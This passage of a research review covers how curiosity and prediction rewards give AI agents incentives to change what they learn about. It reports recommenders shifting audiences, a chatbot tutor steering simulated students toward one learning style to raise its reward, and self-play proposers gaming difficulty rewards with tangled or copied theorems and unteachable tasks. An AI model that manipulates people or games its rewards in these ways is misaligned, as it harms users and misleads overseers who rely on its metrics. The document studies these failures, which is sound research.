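Of these eight studies, only those in the last three rows let changes outlast a single attempt or game. None of those three rewarded the agent's own actions for learning progress. Hou and colleagues did reward actions for learning progress, and in some of their Atari games an agent's changes last until the game ends. But they measured how much ground the agents covered and how many points they scored, so their results don't show whether any agent changed its world to have more to learn.

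## Studies in which the thing being learned is a person or another agent

People adapt to whatever they interact with, whereas a ramp follows the same rules however long a robot plays with it. An agent that has to predict a person can therefore improve its predictions by learning more about the person, or it can take a shortcut and make the person easier to predict.

Suppose an assistant tries to predict which of four lunches someone will order. At first all four look equally likely, so each order carries 2 bits of surprise. The assistant might discover that the choice depends mostly on the weather, which reduces the surprise to half a bit. Or it might persuade the person to order soup every day, which reduces it to zero. A reward for accurate predictions, or for avoiding surprise, is therefore higher when the assistant changes the person's habits than when it learns how they choose.

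Other rewards would encourage the assistant to treat the same person differently. With a prediction-error reward, it would gain by keeping the person's orders erratic. A learning-progress reward would stop after the few days the assistant needed to learn the soup habit, so it would then have a reason to talk the person into a new one. If the designer tested the assistant only on orders recorded before it first spoke, it would gain nothing by changing the person's habits, because a new habit doesn't help to predict old lunches.

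### Incentives that ordinary training hides

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learner's own outputs cause in the data it later receives. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if it exists but training wouldn't lead the learner to act on it.

Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news recommender that designers score on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning what its readers like, but also by driving away readers who are hard to predict or changing the interests of those who stay. Krueger and colleagues regard the last two methods as cheating, because the recommender changes its task instead of solving it. The designers asked only for accuracy and didn't specify how to achieve it.

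Krueger and colleagues add that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from creating an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve preferences might try to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument. The researchers therefore often prefer to remove the incentive to change preferences without adding one to preserve them.

Two very simple tests were built to find out which training methods bring out hidden incentives. In one, a learner has to predict two numbers each round. Both are random with an average of zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just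 over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes all the error on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

Ordinary training passed this test because it adjusts each guess to reduce the error in the current round, and a guess above 0.5 increases that error. The benefit of a higher guess comes one round later, and training doesn't credit the guess for it.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side, without changing how the learners were scored. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the test. Some copies happen to guess above 0.5, which makes their later errors smaller, so the selection step spreads them. A larger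 population is more likely to contain such copies, and shorter intervals give the selection step more chances to favour them.

The other test is the prisoner's dilemma game in which an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward in each round depends on its last two choices:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

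Defecting always gives 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but an agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. When the discount factor γ was zero, agents almost never learned to cooperate under ordinary training but often did under population-based training.

The experimenters found two separate reasons for this. One is that the selection step evaluates agents over a longer period than their own training does. When they replaced the selection step with a different outer training process that added up rewards across rounds, cooperation still appeared, but only if the total covered more than one round.

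The other reason is a false correlation, which can mislead an agent even without an outer process. Q-learning with γ at zero estimates the average immediate reward for each action. An agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and usually defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimate for cooperation can then be about as high as its estimate for defection, although defecting would have given more in every round.

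This second failure needed a contrived start, in which the Q-learning agent had an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and its first round was set to follow a cooperation. Of 30 agents that started this way, 10 came to cooperate most of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 rounds still showed the behaviour. Without this start, the agents always learned to defect. The failure is therefore possible, but these results don't suggest that it is common.

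### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, in which they run several copies of the environment and rotate the learners among them. If a learner gives up reward now to improve the next round, it will be in a different copy by then, and another learner will get the benefit. Population-based training compares learners with one another, so giving up the reward helps a competitor.

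In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. All 30 Q-learning agents also passed. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with a selection step after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The same remedy failed in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a user, picking loyal types more often, and a small neural network chooses which type of article to put at the top. The user clicks on an article. That type of user then becomes more or less loyal depending on its interest in the top article, and its interest in the top article's type always grows a little.

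Audiences therefore drift in this simulation however the experimenters train the recommender, so the useful comparison is between recommenders with and without population-based training. Here, that training copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps. Over 20 trials, it made the recommenders accurate sooner, changed the audience and its interests faster, and changed the interests more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

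Greater accuracy might itself cause more drift, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Those with population-based training caused more drift than those without it when accuracy was above 60 per cent, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

Context swapping had no significant effect on the drift that came with population-based training (PBT), and it made learning worse for recommenders trained without PBT. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping doesn't suit this environment, because copies of the environment soon diverge. A recommender that has adapted to one audience then moves to another with different tastes, where it may need to behave differently to do best.

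They call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", and its result depends on some of its settings. For instance, the users have to start out roughly evenly divided between types, and the mix of users has to change faster than their interests. The simulation also rewards accuracy, not learning progress. Among intrinsic rewards, accuracy is most like surprise minimisation, since both are highest when the data become easy to predict. The main lesson for curious agents is that a designer who adds an outer selection step to training, perhaps only to tune a learning rate, can bring out an incentive that was already there.

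### A teacher rewarded for knowing its student

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, used a reward closer to curiosity, and language models instead of small networks. They wanted chatbots to learn what kind of person they are talking to and adapt. The usual training gives a chatbot one score at the end of a conversation, which doesn't show which early question was useful. This training also tends to produce behavior that suits the largest group of users.

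The method uses four language models. One is the chatbot being trained, another plays the user, and a third scores the whole conversation. The fourth, called the user model, reads the conversation after every turn and estimates how likely the user is to belong to each of several types. The chatbot receives an extra reward based on these estimates.

In the main teaching experiment, the chatbot taught a simulated student who preferred to learn either from stories or from hands-on work. Wan and colleagues compared several versions of the extra reward. An accuracy reward depends on the probability that the user model assigns to the student's true style. An entropy reward depends only on how certain the user model is, whichever style it favours. The table shows simplified versions of both for a student who prefers stories, with the entropy reward equal to 1 bit minus the remaining uncertainty.

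| User model's estimate | Accuracy reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 95% stories | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 50% stories, 50% hands-on | 0.50 | 0 |
| 95% hands-on | 0.05 | 0.71 |

The entropy reward is as high for a confident wrong answer as for a confident correct one. A teacher can therefore get the full reward without learning anything about its students, by making every student look like a hands-on learner.

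The trained teacher did roughly this. Google's Gemini model compared the teacher's conversations with those of a baseline teacher, trained without the extra reward, and judged which teacher had adapted better to the student. The teacher trained on the entropy reward won 96 per cent of the comparisons with hands-on students, but 0.5 per cent with students who preferred stories. If the two kinds of student are equally common, its average win rate is about 48 per cent, so a designer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the reward made almost no difference.

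The teacher insisted on hands-on work even when a student had said they preferred stories. In one sample dialogue, the student ended up adopting the teacher's preference. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it to the teacher trying to get the user model to classify the student as one particular type.

Their explanation leaves open how much the teacher changed the student and how much it only made the user model's estimate of the student wrong. The user model's only input is the text of the conversation, so if the teacher talks enough about experiments and activities, the text may look like a lesson with a hands-on student whatever the student wants. If the student also starts asking for activities, the teacher has changed the student's behaviour. The sample dialogue shows that this can happen, but the win rates would look much the same in either case.

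Any change in the student also lasted no longer than one conversation. The simulated student's true style stays fixed throughout the conversation, and the next conversation starts afresh. A new teacher who took over halfway through a lesson would find a student who now asked for hands-on work, but that change would be gone by the next lesson. With a real pupil who came back every day, the effect could build up.

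Context swapping would be hard to apply here. In the prisoner's dilemma game, the benefit arrives a round later, after the learner has moved to another environment. A teacher that steers a student, however, starts earning its reward in the same conversation, so the experimenters would have to swap teachers mid-lesson.

The baseline teacher also found a shortcut. It had no reward for knowing the student, and the model that scored its conversations didn't take the student's type into account. It settled on a style that Wan and colleagues describe as "role-playing video", which scored well although none of the students truly preferred it. Such behaviour can therefore arise without a reward for certainty, because training against any fixed model that stands in for a person can teach a chatbot to exploit that model's weaknesses. But the extreme split between the two kinds of student is what one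 would expect from a reward that ignores which style the student truly prefers.

### Why some of the lessons got longer

The accuracy rewards did not lead to the steering, and all of them significantly improved how well the teacher adapted. Rewarding accuracy at every turn made the conversations longer, but rewarding the change in accuracy did not.

If the user model soon gives the true style a probability of 0.9 and stays there, a per-turn reward adds up to about 9 over ten turns and 18 over twenty. The teacher therefore gains by keeping the student talking after it has learned the student's style. With a starting probability of 0.5, a reward for the change in probability from one turn to the next adds up to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, however long the lesson lasts. The curious *Pong* players also prolonged their games, though their reward came from prediction errors.

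Rewards for the change are potential-based, which in theory leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. They also lowered conversation quality less in this experiment. One of them, based on the change in the true style's log probability, produced conversations that Gemini rated significantly better than the baseline's.

Rewarding the change in certainty would not by itself stop a teacher from steering its students. If the user model goes from complete uncertainty to near certainty about the wrong style, the teacher still receives a reward for the 0.71-bit rise in certainty. To cancel this reward, the designer would have to subtract the final certainty when the conversation ends, as the potential-based theorem requires. The accuracy rewards avoid this problem because they depend on the right answer.

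Wan and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gives health advice. It asks questions over several turns and then recommends an exercise plan, and it scores only if the plan fits the simulated user's profile. The chatbot succeeded 54 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5 per cent after the standard kind, and up to 87.5 per cent with the extra reward. They think it memorised links between superficial details and plans under standard training, but learned to ask questions that tell users apart when given the extra reward. The profile is fixed before the conversation starts, so persuading a user to like a different plan wouldn't have helped the chatbot score.

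This is how a reward for learning about people should work, but it depends on knowing each user's type during training. The experimenters knew the types because they had written the profiles, and they acknowledge that a user's type is unobservable in most real settings. A designer could ask real students which style they prefer, but a teacher that can talk students into hands-on work can also change their answers. Asking before the first lesson would avoid this, much like testing the lunch assistant only on old orders, but it would also penalize a teacher whose student had discovered a real liking for experiments.

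The study is also limited as evidence about curiosity, because its entropy reward was for certainty and not for progress in learning. The user model was a fixed classifier, so it never got better at classifying students. Only its estimate for the current student changed during the conversation. A true learning-progress reward would be zero for a student whom the user model could already classify, so it might produce less steering towards one style, or it might lead a teacher to move students from one style to another. The experiment doesn't test either possibility, and all its students were language models.

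NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later published the paper in its 2025 proceedings. The abstract there describes the method as a way to personalise conversations while maintaining their quality. The project's web page still includes the warning about rewards that ignore the user's true type.

### When steadier people are the goal

Some designers want an agent to make people more predictable. As wind and solar power replace power stations that can run on demand, electricity grids need customers to shift their use to hours when energy is plentiful. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) simulated an office in which a controller sets hourly electricity prices. The simulated workers change their habits to pay less, and the controller tries to reduce the building's electricity bill.

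The experimenters added a surprise-minimising reward of the type used in the *Tetris* experiments. For each hour, the agent keeps the mean μ and standard deviation σ of past energy use. When the latest use is s, that hour contributes

−log σ − (s − μ)² / 2σ²

If the office normally uses 10 units in an hour, with a standard deviation of 2, a day with 10 units contributes −0.69 and a day with 14 contributes −2.69. If the workers' habits become steadier and the standard deviation falls to 1, a day with 10 units contributes 0. The controller therefore gains when people use the same amount each day, and gains more as their habits become more regular.

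Arnold and colleagues explicitly equate minimising the agent's surprise with minimising day-to-day changes in people's energy use. They argue that people also benefit from a stable system, and they expected regular habits to make the controller's task easier to learn.

In the simulation, the controller with the extra reward reached its final performance after about 50,000 steps, while a controller without it took about 110,000. Both eventually reduced the building's costs equally well. Throughout training, energy use was more consistent from day to day under the controller with the extra reward, though it became more consistent under the ordinary controller too.

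The surprise-minimising reward worked best at a weight of about 0.12. At 0.01 it made no noticeable difference, and at 0.25 or more the controller did worse than one without it and never reached the best prices. The experimenters suspect that too strong a preference for familiar days stopped the controller from exploring.

The controller also moved people's energy use out of the expensive hours and into a tall peak just before them. The pattern was very regular and saved the building money, but it would strain the grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues blame the rest of the reward, which didn't account for effects on the grid, and propose adding a term that spreads demand out. Their point is fair, since the ordinary controller also shifted demand away from the expensive hours. Still, the reward for steadiness made the pattern more consistent without measuring whether the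 pattern was good.

These workers were simulated with simple rules. Each step represented a day, so 50,000 steps would take about 137 years in a real office. The experimenters wanted a faster learner, partly because real trials are costly. They proposed an experiment in a real office building but had not run it. Neither their paper nor the dialogue study reports a deployed system trained on a reward for knowing or predicting people.

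### Whether curious agents seek each other out

People are harder to predict than objects, so one might expect a curious agent to spend its time with other agents. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero tested this in *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), using a game that psychologists have used to study how people recognise one another.

In one task, two agents move around a circle and can't see anything. Each feels the same buzz when it crosses any of three things: the other agent, a stationary object that only it can detect, or the other agent's "shadow", which follows the other agent at a fixed distance. When the two agents meet, both feel the buzz, but when one crosses the other's shadow, only the one crossing it does. When pairs of people do the task, each moving a marker with a mouse, they spend most of their time interacting with each other.

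Each artificial agent had a small network that predicted whether the next step would bring a buzz, and how confident it was, p. Its curiosity reward was

r = 1 − p if the prediction was right, and pⁿ if it was wrong

With a confidence of 95 per cent and n set to 4, the agent receives a reward of 0.05 for a correct prediction and 0.81 for a mistake. It does best by finding situations where its confident predictions turn out wrong. This is a type of prediction-error reward, and it does not reward the agent for becoming more accurate.

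Across five runs, the curious agents showed no overall preference for each other. In the run the paper follows in detail, they strongly preferred each other for a short time early in training, then lost the preference. The agents would make a series of predictable crossings with something, move away, then return to make more. In the sample episodes, their reward rose faster when they interacted with the other agent or its shadow, but this didn't produce a lasting preference. Fernando and colleagues explain that the prediction network always has some weakness, so an agent can find a way to cause prediction errors with almost anything.

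This result bears only slightly on Musk's expectation that a curious AI would find people especially interesting, because the agents could exchange only buzzes, so a partner had little chance to be interesting. It does show that a curious agent may not settle on an unpredictable companion, even when it gets reward faster from the companion than from an object that never moves.

The agents did prefer each other when Fernando and colleagues rewarded them for being understood. They tried three ways of measuring this:

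- An imitation reward paid an agent for repeating a pattern of crossings that it had just felt, or for feeling its own pattern come back.
- An influence reward paid for a recent rise in how much the agent's actions told it about what it felt next, and the reverse.
- An anticipation test used the influence reward but delayed every action by two steps, so that agents could coordinate only by acting before they felt the other's move.

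In all three cases the agents spent more time with each other than with the objects or shadows. With the delay, they learned to travel round the circle together, stopping now and then to let the other catch up. The stationary object couldn't imitate or respond, so it gave no reward for imitation or influence. These rewards favour company almost by design, and the finding is that the agents learned to seek it through training.

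The last experiment comes closest to one agent steering another. The experimenters gave one agent a private signal indicating one half of the circle. That agent earned 1 point for every step its partner spent in that half and lost 1 for every step in the other. The partner's position earned it no points. The partner didn't cooperate without the influence reward, but when that reward was included, the first agent learned to guide its partner to the correct half by using their interaction as a reward.

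This was possible because the partner's own intrinsic reward came from interacting, so the other agent could offer interaction where it wanted the partner to go. When the experimenters removed the part of the reward that agents received for being influenced, the two still met as often as before in the original game, but the guiding worked less well. An agent that is rewarded for interacting with others is easier for them to lead, whether or not it benefits from being led.

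Both agents learned at the same time and always with the same partner, so each trained in an environment that the other was changing. Fernando and colleagues don't expect the policies to work with a different partner, and suggest drawing pairs at random from a larger group to find out whether agents could learn to do this with any partner.

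## Language-model training in which one model writes tasks for another

Many language models learn to reason by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check, but people can't write hard new problems fast enough. One way round this is self-play, in which one model, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, attempts them. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for problems that suit the solver's current ability. The two can be separate models or a single model with two different prompts.

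A model that writes tasks for another model to solve is the most direct current case of an agent with a reason to change what there is to learn. This proposer's only action is to write a task, and unlike the robot that has mastered its room, it earns its reward almost immediately, when the solver attempts the task. The changes can also last, because several systems store and reuse the tasks they accept. A new solver introduced halfway through training would therefore train on problems the proposer had written.

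Designers want the proposer to keep finding problems slightly beyond the solver's reach, because such problems make a good curriculum. The proposer is exploiting its reward when its problems earn a high reward but the solver learns nothing from them. The clearest way to tell the two apart is to test the solver on problems that the proposer didn't write.

### A reward for difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to write puzzles and to solve them, without any human-written problems. Training started from one program, which returned its input. In each round the model was given a few of its earlier puzzles and wrote new ones. Solving a puzzle meant finding a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fitted some examples. Python ran the programs to find the right answers. The model then attempted each puzzle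 several times.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s when 0 < s < 1, and 0 when s = 0 or s = 1

A puzzle that the solver solves 25% of the time earns a reward of 0.75, and one that it solves 75% of the time earns 0.25. A puzzle that the solver always or never solves earns none of this reward.

A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 40.2 per cent on standard coding and maths tests before training and 50.4 per cent afterwards. It was trained only on its own puzzles, so the proposer's puzzles were a useful curriculum.

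Zhao and colleagues say that this formula favours moderate difficulty, but that depends on how many attempts the solver gets. Suppose its true chance of solving a puzzle is p, and it makes eight attempts. The average reward is then

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

where the second term is the chance that all eight attempts fail. The average is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 26 per cent. With 64 attempts it would be highest when p is about 6 per cent, so a designer who measures the solve rate more carefully also pushes the proposer towards harder puzzles.

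The paper describes its proposer as maximising learning progress, but the reward formula measures only difficulty. If a puzzle has four possible answers and the solver can only guess, its solve rate stays near 25 per cent however long it practises. The formula can therefore keep rewarding the proposer for a puzzle that the solver cannot learn, just as some curiosity rewards can keep an agent watching television static.

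Zhao and colleagues try to exclude random programs by running each one twice and comparing the outputs. A program that prints the result of a coin toss would still pass half the time. The check also allows deterministic programs that a model can't learn from, such as one that encrypts its input and then prints one of four letters.

### Measuring whether a task teaches anything

A designer could instead train the solver on the new tasks and see whether it improves. SOAR, a method that Sundaram and colleagues introduced in 2026, does this with a copy of the solver. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), SOAR trains the copy on a group of new problems and tests it on a separate set of hard reference problems. If the copy's accuracy rises from 10 to 13 per cent, for example, every problem in the group receives a reward of 3 percentage points.

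SOAR's reward comes closest to a true learning-progress reward, but it takes a lot of computing. In the version that *CompassPlay* rebuilt for comparison, each step needed 16 separate training runs, and 256 problems shared at most four different reward values. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, and the solver ended with lower scores in coding and maths than it started with. These results are weak evidence against SOAR itself, because the comparison was run only once and departed from the original recipe in five ways.

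The method proposed in *CompassPlay* estimates the benefit without training a copy. Training on a problem nudges each of the solver's weights up or down, and the gradient is the list of those nudges. The proposer's reward compares the gradient for its own task, g, with the gradient for the reference problems, g_ref:

r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The result is 1 if both would push the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Only tasks that the solver sometimes but not always solves can earn this reward.

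With 32 maths problems as the reference, the solver averaged 58.4 per cent on coding tests, against 56.9 per cent with the difficulty reward. In maths it averaged 50.4 per cent against 47.7, but its three runs differed by about as much as that gap. A single run that trained only the solver scored 55.0 per cent in coding and 48.0 in maths, so training the proposer for difficulty seems to have helped with coding but not with maths.

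| Yardstick | What earns the proposer a reward | What the yardstick can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | Tasks that the solver often fails but sometimes solves | Whether practice would help |
| Improvement of a trained copy | Groups of tasks that raise accuracy on reference problems | Which tasks in the group helped |
| Gradient alignment | Tasks that push the weights the same way as the reference problems | How much the solver still has to learn |

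Gradient alignment divides by the lengths of the two gradients, which stops a proposer from scoring well just because its tasks cause large changes. Its weakness is that this division also removes information about how much the solver has left to learn. A task could keep a score near 1 even when the solver has almost mastered the reference problems.

Tutoring raises the same difficulty. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards a tutoring model for how much a student model learns, and finds that whether this reward favours teaching over giving the student the answer depends on how one measures learning. It recommends rewarding the tutor for what students can do on their own.

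### Copies, tangled theorems and impossible bugs

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies had. Their solver had to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver hadn't yet proved and wrote a related one that was supposed to be easier.

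When the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, its theorems became long and tangled. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length, and more than 80 per cent came to join several alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original theorems. Such a conclusion is true if any one of its alternatives is, so a proposer can make a theorem very awkward and still keep it provable.

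Bailey and colleagues then added a Guide, a model that scores each new theorem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved one. They multiplied the proposer's reward by this score. The proposer kept writing theorems much like the originals. The solver had fewer usable theorems to practise on, but it proved more of the 3,323. They estimate from fitted curves that it would eventually prove 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without. This 1.6-point difference is small, though it is above the 1.1 points below which they advise caution.

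The solver did better with the tangled theorems than when it practised on the 3,323 theorems alone. The tangled theorems also helped more than those from a proposer that never learned, whose full range the solver soon mastered. A proposer's theorems did not help only when it had no Guide and never saw the unsolved theorems. That proposer wrote many difficult problems, but its solver did no better than one without a proposer.

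Gradient alignment led to a different shortcut. *CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 theorems but showed the proposer a "seed", a theorem that the solver had already proved. The reference gradient came from the proof of that seed, and the proposer learned to match it in the easiest way, by copying the seed. By iteration 75, 96 per cent of the theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies of their seeds. With the difficulty reward, the share was below 1 per cent by iteration 40, probably because a solver can easily prove a theorem again, so a copy earns little.

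Many of the copies differed from their seeds only in the names. In an audit at iteration 39, 77.5 per cent of the theorems matched their seeds exactly after the names were standardized.

To discourage this, *CompassPlay* multiplied the alignment score by a novelty factor, 1 − J. J is the number of distinct symbols and words that the theorem shares with its seed, divided by the number that appear in either. A copy with an alignment of 0.95 and a J of 0.9 scores 0.095, while a new theorem with an alignment of 0.5 and a J of 0.4 scores 0.3. The share of near-copies stayed below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 to 150. A proposer might evade this factor by changing more of the names, but the audit found that exact copies under new names made up only 1 per cent.

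The copying did surprisingly little harm. Compared with its results under the difficulty reward, the solver had proved about 3 more of the target theorems with plain alignment, about 14 more with alignment and the novelty factor, and about 8 fewer with a reward for novelty alone, averaged over the period the paper compares. These differences are small among some 2,000 proved theorems, and each method had one run.

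In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded the proposer using a prediction instead of the solver's attempts. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a task would be suitably hard, and used its score as the reward. On programming puzzles, the share of tasks that the real solver got right in one to three of eight attempts rose from 10 to 20 per cent. But about 74 per cent of the tasks were now about sorting and ordering, whereas the most common topic before training had made up 32 per cent.

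The probe that led to these puzzles was right only about 65 per cent of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would give 50, so the proposer had many errors to exploit. Using the lower score of two probes reduced the most common topic's share only to 69 per cent. Adding a probe trained on the first one's mistakes brought the share back to 32 per cent and kept about half of the gain in suitable tasks, though Wolf and colleagues ran this version only once. When they used the added probe alone, the proposer switched to very easy text puzzles, and the solver solved 89 per cent of them on every attempt.

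The same method also trained a model to plant bugs in real software for another model to repair. In software it had trained on, the share of suitably difficult bugs rose from 22 to 27 per cent, but the share that the solver never fixed, and that were therefore useless for training, rose from 17 to 55 per cent.

### Task gates

A gate decides which of the proposer's tasks the solver trains on. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much a gate matters when the solver has to predict what a Python program will print. Their gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. They rewarded the solver either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other answers to the same question.

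They also repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always produce a single whole number. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training. Before training, accuracy was about 14 per cent in Python and 53 per cent in the tiny language.

| What the solver's reward depended on | Python, with gate | Python, no gate | Tiny language, with gate | Tiny language, no gate |
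|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's real output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agreement among its own answers | 67% | 0.2–0.7% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

Without the gate, the proposer filled the pool with Python programs whose output depended on hidden randomness, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects. A solver can't learn to predict such outputs, even when it is rewarded for matching the real output. The tiny language makes ambiguous programs impossible, and a solver rewarded for predicting the real output in that language kept roughly its original accuracy.

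In both languages, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. In Python, the gap between its reward and its true accuracy was almost as large as possible within about 200 steps. Scoring the proposer against real outputs sped up this failure. Pu and colleagues think that such a proposer wrote cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers could converge more easily.

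Test accuracy in Python was still 65 per cent when the gate let through 20 per cent of the programs it should have rejected, but it fell to 0.4 per cent when the gate let through 40 per cent. Letting through even 5 per cent widened the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. A designer who watched only the test scores would have missed this early warning.

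Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward, and that no reward they tried was enough without it. However, they define the proposer's reward as 1 − s even when s is zero, so a program with an unpredictable output can earn the maximum reward. A reward that gave nothing for impossible tasks, as in Absolute Zero, might have worked better without a gate.

The gate didn't give the solver an endless supply of suitable tasks either. Although the proposer had an incentive to keep finding them, fewer than 1 per cent of its tasks entered the pool late in training. In the run that used real outputs for both roles, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, made slower progress on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving.

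Other systems use stricter checks. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses formal proofs that a program meets its specification, and calls the resulting reward non-exploitable. That description fits the solver's reward, since a wrong program can't pass. But it doesn't cover the proposer's choice of tasks, because Lean accepted proofs of all the tangled theorems and renamed seeds.

When there is no checker for the answers, a system may have to rely on agreement among them. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the solver answers each such question several times, and its majority answer counts as correct. The proposer earns a reward when some but not all of the answers match. A question with two reasonable readings could therefore earn the full reward by splitting the solver's answers.

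In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explored a simulated environment, announced a task and then had to complete it to show that it was possible. The resulting state became the test for the solver. The proposer's difficulty reward was 1 − |2s − 1|, where s is the solver's success rate, so it was highest when the solver succeeded half the time. In AppWorld, a test with simulated apps, a solver trained this way completed 46 per cent of tasks, against 29 per cent when the proposer wrote tasks without trying them.

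The proposer also earned a bonus for every intermediate step that it marked as a subtask, which could have led it to pad its tasks. The number of subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 per task. But a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final result than in a version without subtasks. The solver also earned partial credit for subtasks, and it reached 60 per cent. This looks more like a better curriculum than exploitation of the bonus. The environment returned to its starting state before the solver began, so the proposer could shape the solver's tasks but could not make lasting changes to the simulated world.

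### Would a proposer gain from a weak solver?

A proposer earns its reward from a solver's failures, so it might earn more reward if the solver stayed weak. It has nothing to gain from holding the solver back if it can always find a harder problem, because it can then keep the solve rate at 25 per cent however strong the solver becomes. But if the proposer is running out of harder problems, as in Pu and colleagues' experiment, it can go on using the old ones if the solver stops learning.

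Suppose the proposer sets the same type of puzzle for ten rounds under the difficulty reward. If the solver learns and its solve rate rises from 25 to 50 to 75 per cent, then stays at 100, the proposer gets 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.5 in total. If the solver can only guess among four answers, the proposer gets 0.75 on average each round, for an expected total of 7.5.

Ordinary training doesn't add up rewards across rounds like this. It credits each task with the reward from the solver's current attempts, before the solver has learned anything from the task. A proposer therefore gets no credit for making the solver weaker in later rounds, so the incentive to do so is hidden in Krueger and colleagues' sense. An outer selection step that kept the proposers with the highest total reward could reveal this incentive. Selecting on the solver's test scores, which developers usually care about, would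 counteract it.

Unteachable tasks could still come to dominate without such selection. Each round of training makes the proposer more likely to write the kinds of task that have just scored well, and once the solver has learned the teachable tasks, only the unteachable ones still score. The drift towards tangled theorems fits this explanation, but Bailey and colleagues didn't test it.

A proposer whose reward is zero for impossible tasks needs an inconsistent solver, not just a weak one. Bailey and colleagues tried a training method that made the solver give nearly the same answer every time, so it either always proved a given theorem or never did. The proposer then received almost no reward and couldn't learn.

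When the proposer and solver share weights, they also share skills, so a proposer that kept the solver weak would probably become worse at writing tasks. This gives it a further reason not to harm the solver. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write and solve planning problems, such as how to run a factory at the lowest cost. Training it only as a solver also made it better at writing problems with correct solutions. Training it in both roles gave it an average test score of 81.6 per cent, compared with 75.1 per cent for solver training alone.

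Zhao and colleagues' scoring points the same way. A correct answer earns the solver 1, and a wrong one in the right format loses 0.5. If both roles count equally, a task with a solve rate s strictly between 0 and 1 brings the shared model

(1 − s) + s − 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.5s

This is 0.625 at a solve rate of 25 per cent and 0.875 at 75 per cent, so the model as a whole earns more when it solves more. In practice, training compares each reward only with the average for the same role and type of task. If a weaker solver raised the rewards of all the proposer's tasks, it would also raise their average, so no task would gain an advantage over the others.

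None of these studies tests whether a proposer learns to keep its solver weak. Wolf and colleagues' solver and the student in *The Assistance Dilemma* stayed fixed while the proposer or tutor trained, so it couldn't have weakened them for later rounds. The theorem-proving experiments are better suited to such a test, because they train the proposer and the solver as separate models. One could credit some proposers with the reward from a single round and others with the total over many rounds, then test both groups' solvers on problems the proposers didn't write. If the proposers credited over many rounds earned more reward but produced weaker solvers, they would have learned to hold their solvers back.
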